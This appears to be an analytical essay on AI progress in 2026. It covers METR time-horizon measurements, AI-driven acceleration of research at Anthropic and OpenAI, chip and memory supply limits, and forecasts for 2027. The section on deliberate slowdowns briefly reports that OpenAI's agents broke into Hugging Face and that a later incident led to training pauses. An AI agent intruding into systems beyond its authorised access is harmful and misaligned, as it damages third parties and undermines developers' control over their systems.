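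The measure then ran short of hard tasks. METR's January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them. It has since warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, so a plateau at that level could come from a shortage of hard tasks as easily as from a stall in the models.

On 20 November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff did not consider any of the results useful.

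### Benchmark tasks and actual research

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. He relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two- to four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks.

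METR's curve can roughly convert these rates into horizons if we take the middle of each range as the task length. By this estimate, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes, though these figures extrapolate far below the shortest tasks in the data.

This calculation supports Naam on the level of ability, since two hours is far less than 16. It also fits his observation that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly than forecast. At 50% success, though, the horizon grew about as fast as METR's. Agents got much better at occasionally finishing longer jobs but hardly better at finishing short ones reliably. OpenAI's researchers may also have given better agents harder work, which would hide some improvement.

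### Faster progress without faster compute growth

The best evidence that methods can make up for slower growth in compute comes from Anthropic, though much of it is secret. METR researchers spent 11 weeks there and published their findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

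If scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute previously grew 14-fold a year, a 1.9-fold speed-up implies

$$14^{1.9}\approx150\ \text{times a year},\qquad\frac{150}{5}\approx30$$

Algorithmic efficiency would therefore have to be growing about 30-fold a year, up from 2.8-fold. That would easily make up for a halving of compute growth, but the 30-fold figure is very sensitive to METR's estimate. Lorica reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 1.4, efficiency would be growing about eightfold a year.

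Much of the acceleration also depends on models the public cannot use. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise stayed on trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. Outsiders can therefore reasonably believe that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but they can't check by how much.

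### When substitutes need the same chips

Substitution has limits because most substitutes require something else that may be scarce. RL and rewriting text both need compute, which takes chips, memory, electricity and money. Even using AI to replace researchers' labour takes a lot of chips. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents that would cost a customer $2,400 a day, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000 per person, although OpenAI's own costs are lower.

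Chip supply is growing quickly, but more slowly than training compute has grown. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate while the largest training run grows fivefold a year, that run's share of the world's chips doubles every year. A 3% share would reach nearly 100% in five years. Longer runs and lower-precision arithmetic can delay this, but developers would have to divert chips from serving customers well before then.

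Memory speed is a separate constraint. To generate a token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory as well as calculate with them. For a model with 50 billion one-byte parameters, the chip performs about 10¹¹ operations and reads 5 × 10¹⁰ bytes per token. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough for 10,000 tokens, but it can read only about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, enough for 67 tokens.

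Developers narrow this gap by processing many customers' requests at once, so that the hardware reads the parameters once for all of them. But each conversation takes up memory, and long reasoning takes up more. The methods that replaced larger pretraining runs therefore increased the demand for memory.

In October 2025 SK Hynix, the leading maker of fast memory for AI chips, said that customers had already reserved its whole output for 2026. The IEA's projection for data centres also allows for shortages of memory and chip packaging. New computing capacity is still doubling about every nine months, so neither shortage has stopped growth so far. But the shortages make it more likely that several inputs will tighten together, as in the last row of the effective-compute table.

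### Forecasts for 2027

Ord wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 that he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". This fits his argument that RL grew quickly only while it was a small part of training. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected progress to slow as training compute and research staff grew more slowly, before counting any help from automated research. They judged that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario of very rapid progress.

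Nine months later they and their colleagues had changed their minds about the overall effect. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. METR's report was their biggest reason. Under even their most aggressive model in August, the speed-up they now infer from that report had less than a 4% chance.

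Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) gives a simple extrapolation, which she calls naive, in which the acceleration compounds and superintelligence arrives within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

| Forecast | Date | Condition |
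|---|---|---|
| Ord: appreciable slowing | 2027 onwards | None stated |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo: slower growth in compute and staff will slow progress | No firm date | Before counting automated research |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Cotra: superintelligence | By about November 2027 | Acceleration compounds |
| Pachocki, in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*: many fundamental advances in pretraining | Possibly as soon as 2027 | AI begins to drive research on training methods |

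These forecasts disagree mainly about whether automated research will outweigh the slower growth of chips and staff. Lifland and Kokotajlo forecast both slower growth in inputs and faster progress, and both could happen in the same year. Ord's forecast would be easier to judge if he had named an index and said how much slowing counts as "appreciable". The forecasts of acceleration describe clearer events, but several rely on the same redacted report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

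### A slowdown that developers choose

If progress slows in 2027, developers may have slowed it deliberately. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (RL) training and held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier RL environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after another incident, and it later shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

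Interruptions this short should hardly show in the data. At 15 points a year, two weeks without progress would put the ECI about 0.6 points below trend. Holding back a model for three months would put a public index nearly four points below trend, even though the developer had already built the model.

A shared limit would have a much larger effect. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross certain levels of perplexity and other measures until they can monitor AI behaviour better. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal does not specify which milestone would lift the limit or who would verify it. If companies adopted it, their published losses would level off at the agreed value, just as they would if pretraining had hit a wall.

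Other evidence could distinguish an agreed limit from a technical wall. Under an agreed limit, developers would stop near the same announced value, while companies outside the agreement kept improving. At a technical wall, results would fall short of what the scaling laws predict, whether or not a developer had signed an agreement. Larsen and colleagues point out that under a perplexity limit developers would go on discovering better training methods without using them. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, capabilities could catch up very quickly, whereas a technical wall would leave no such backlog of unused methods.

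A company can publicly support slowing down without doing so itself. Amodei called in September for the industry to pace its progress, but Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing as saying that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A developer whose training run had disappointed would also have a good reason to describe the delay as caution. Attributing a slowdown to either caution or disappointing results would require dated commitments and records of compute and loss from before and after the change.
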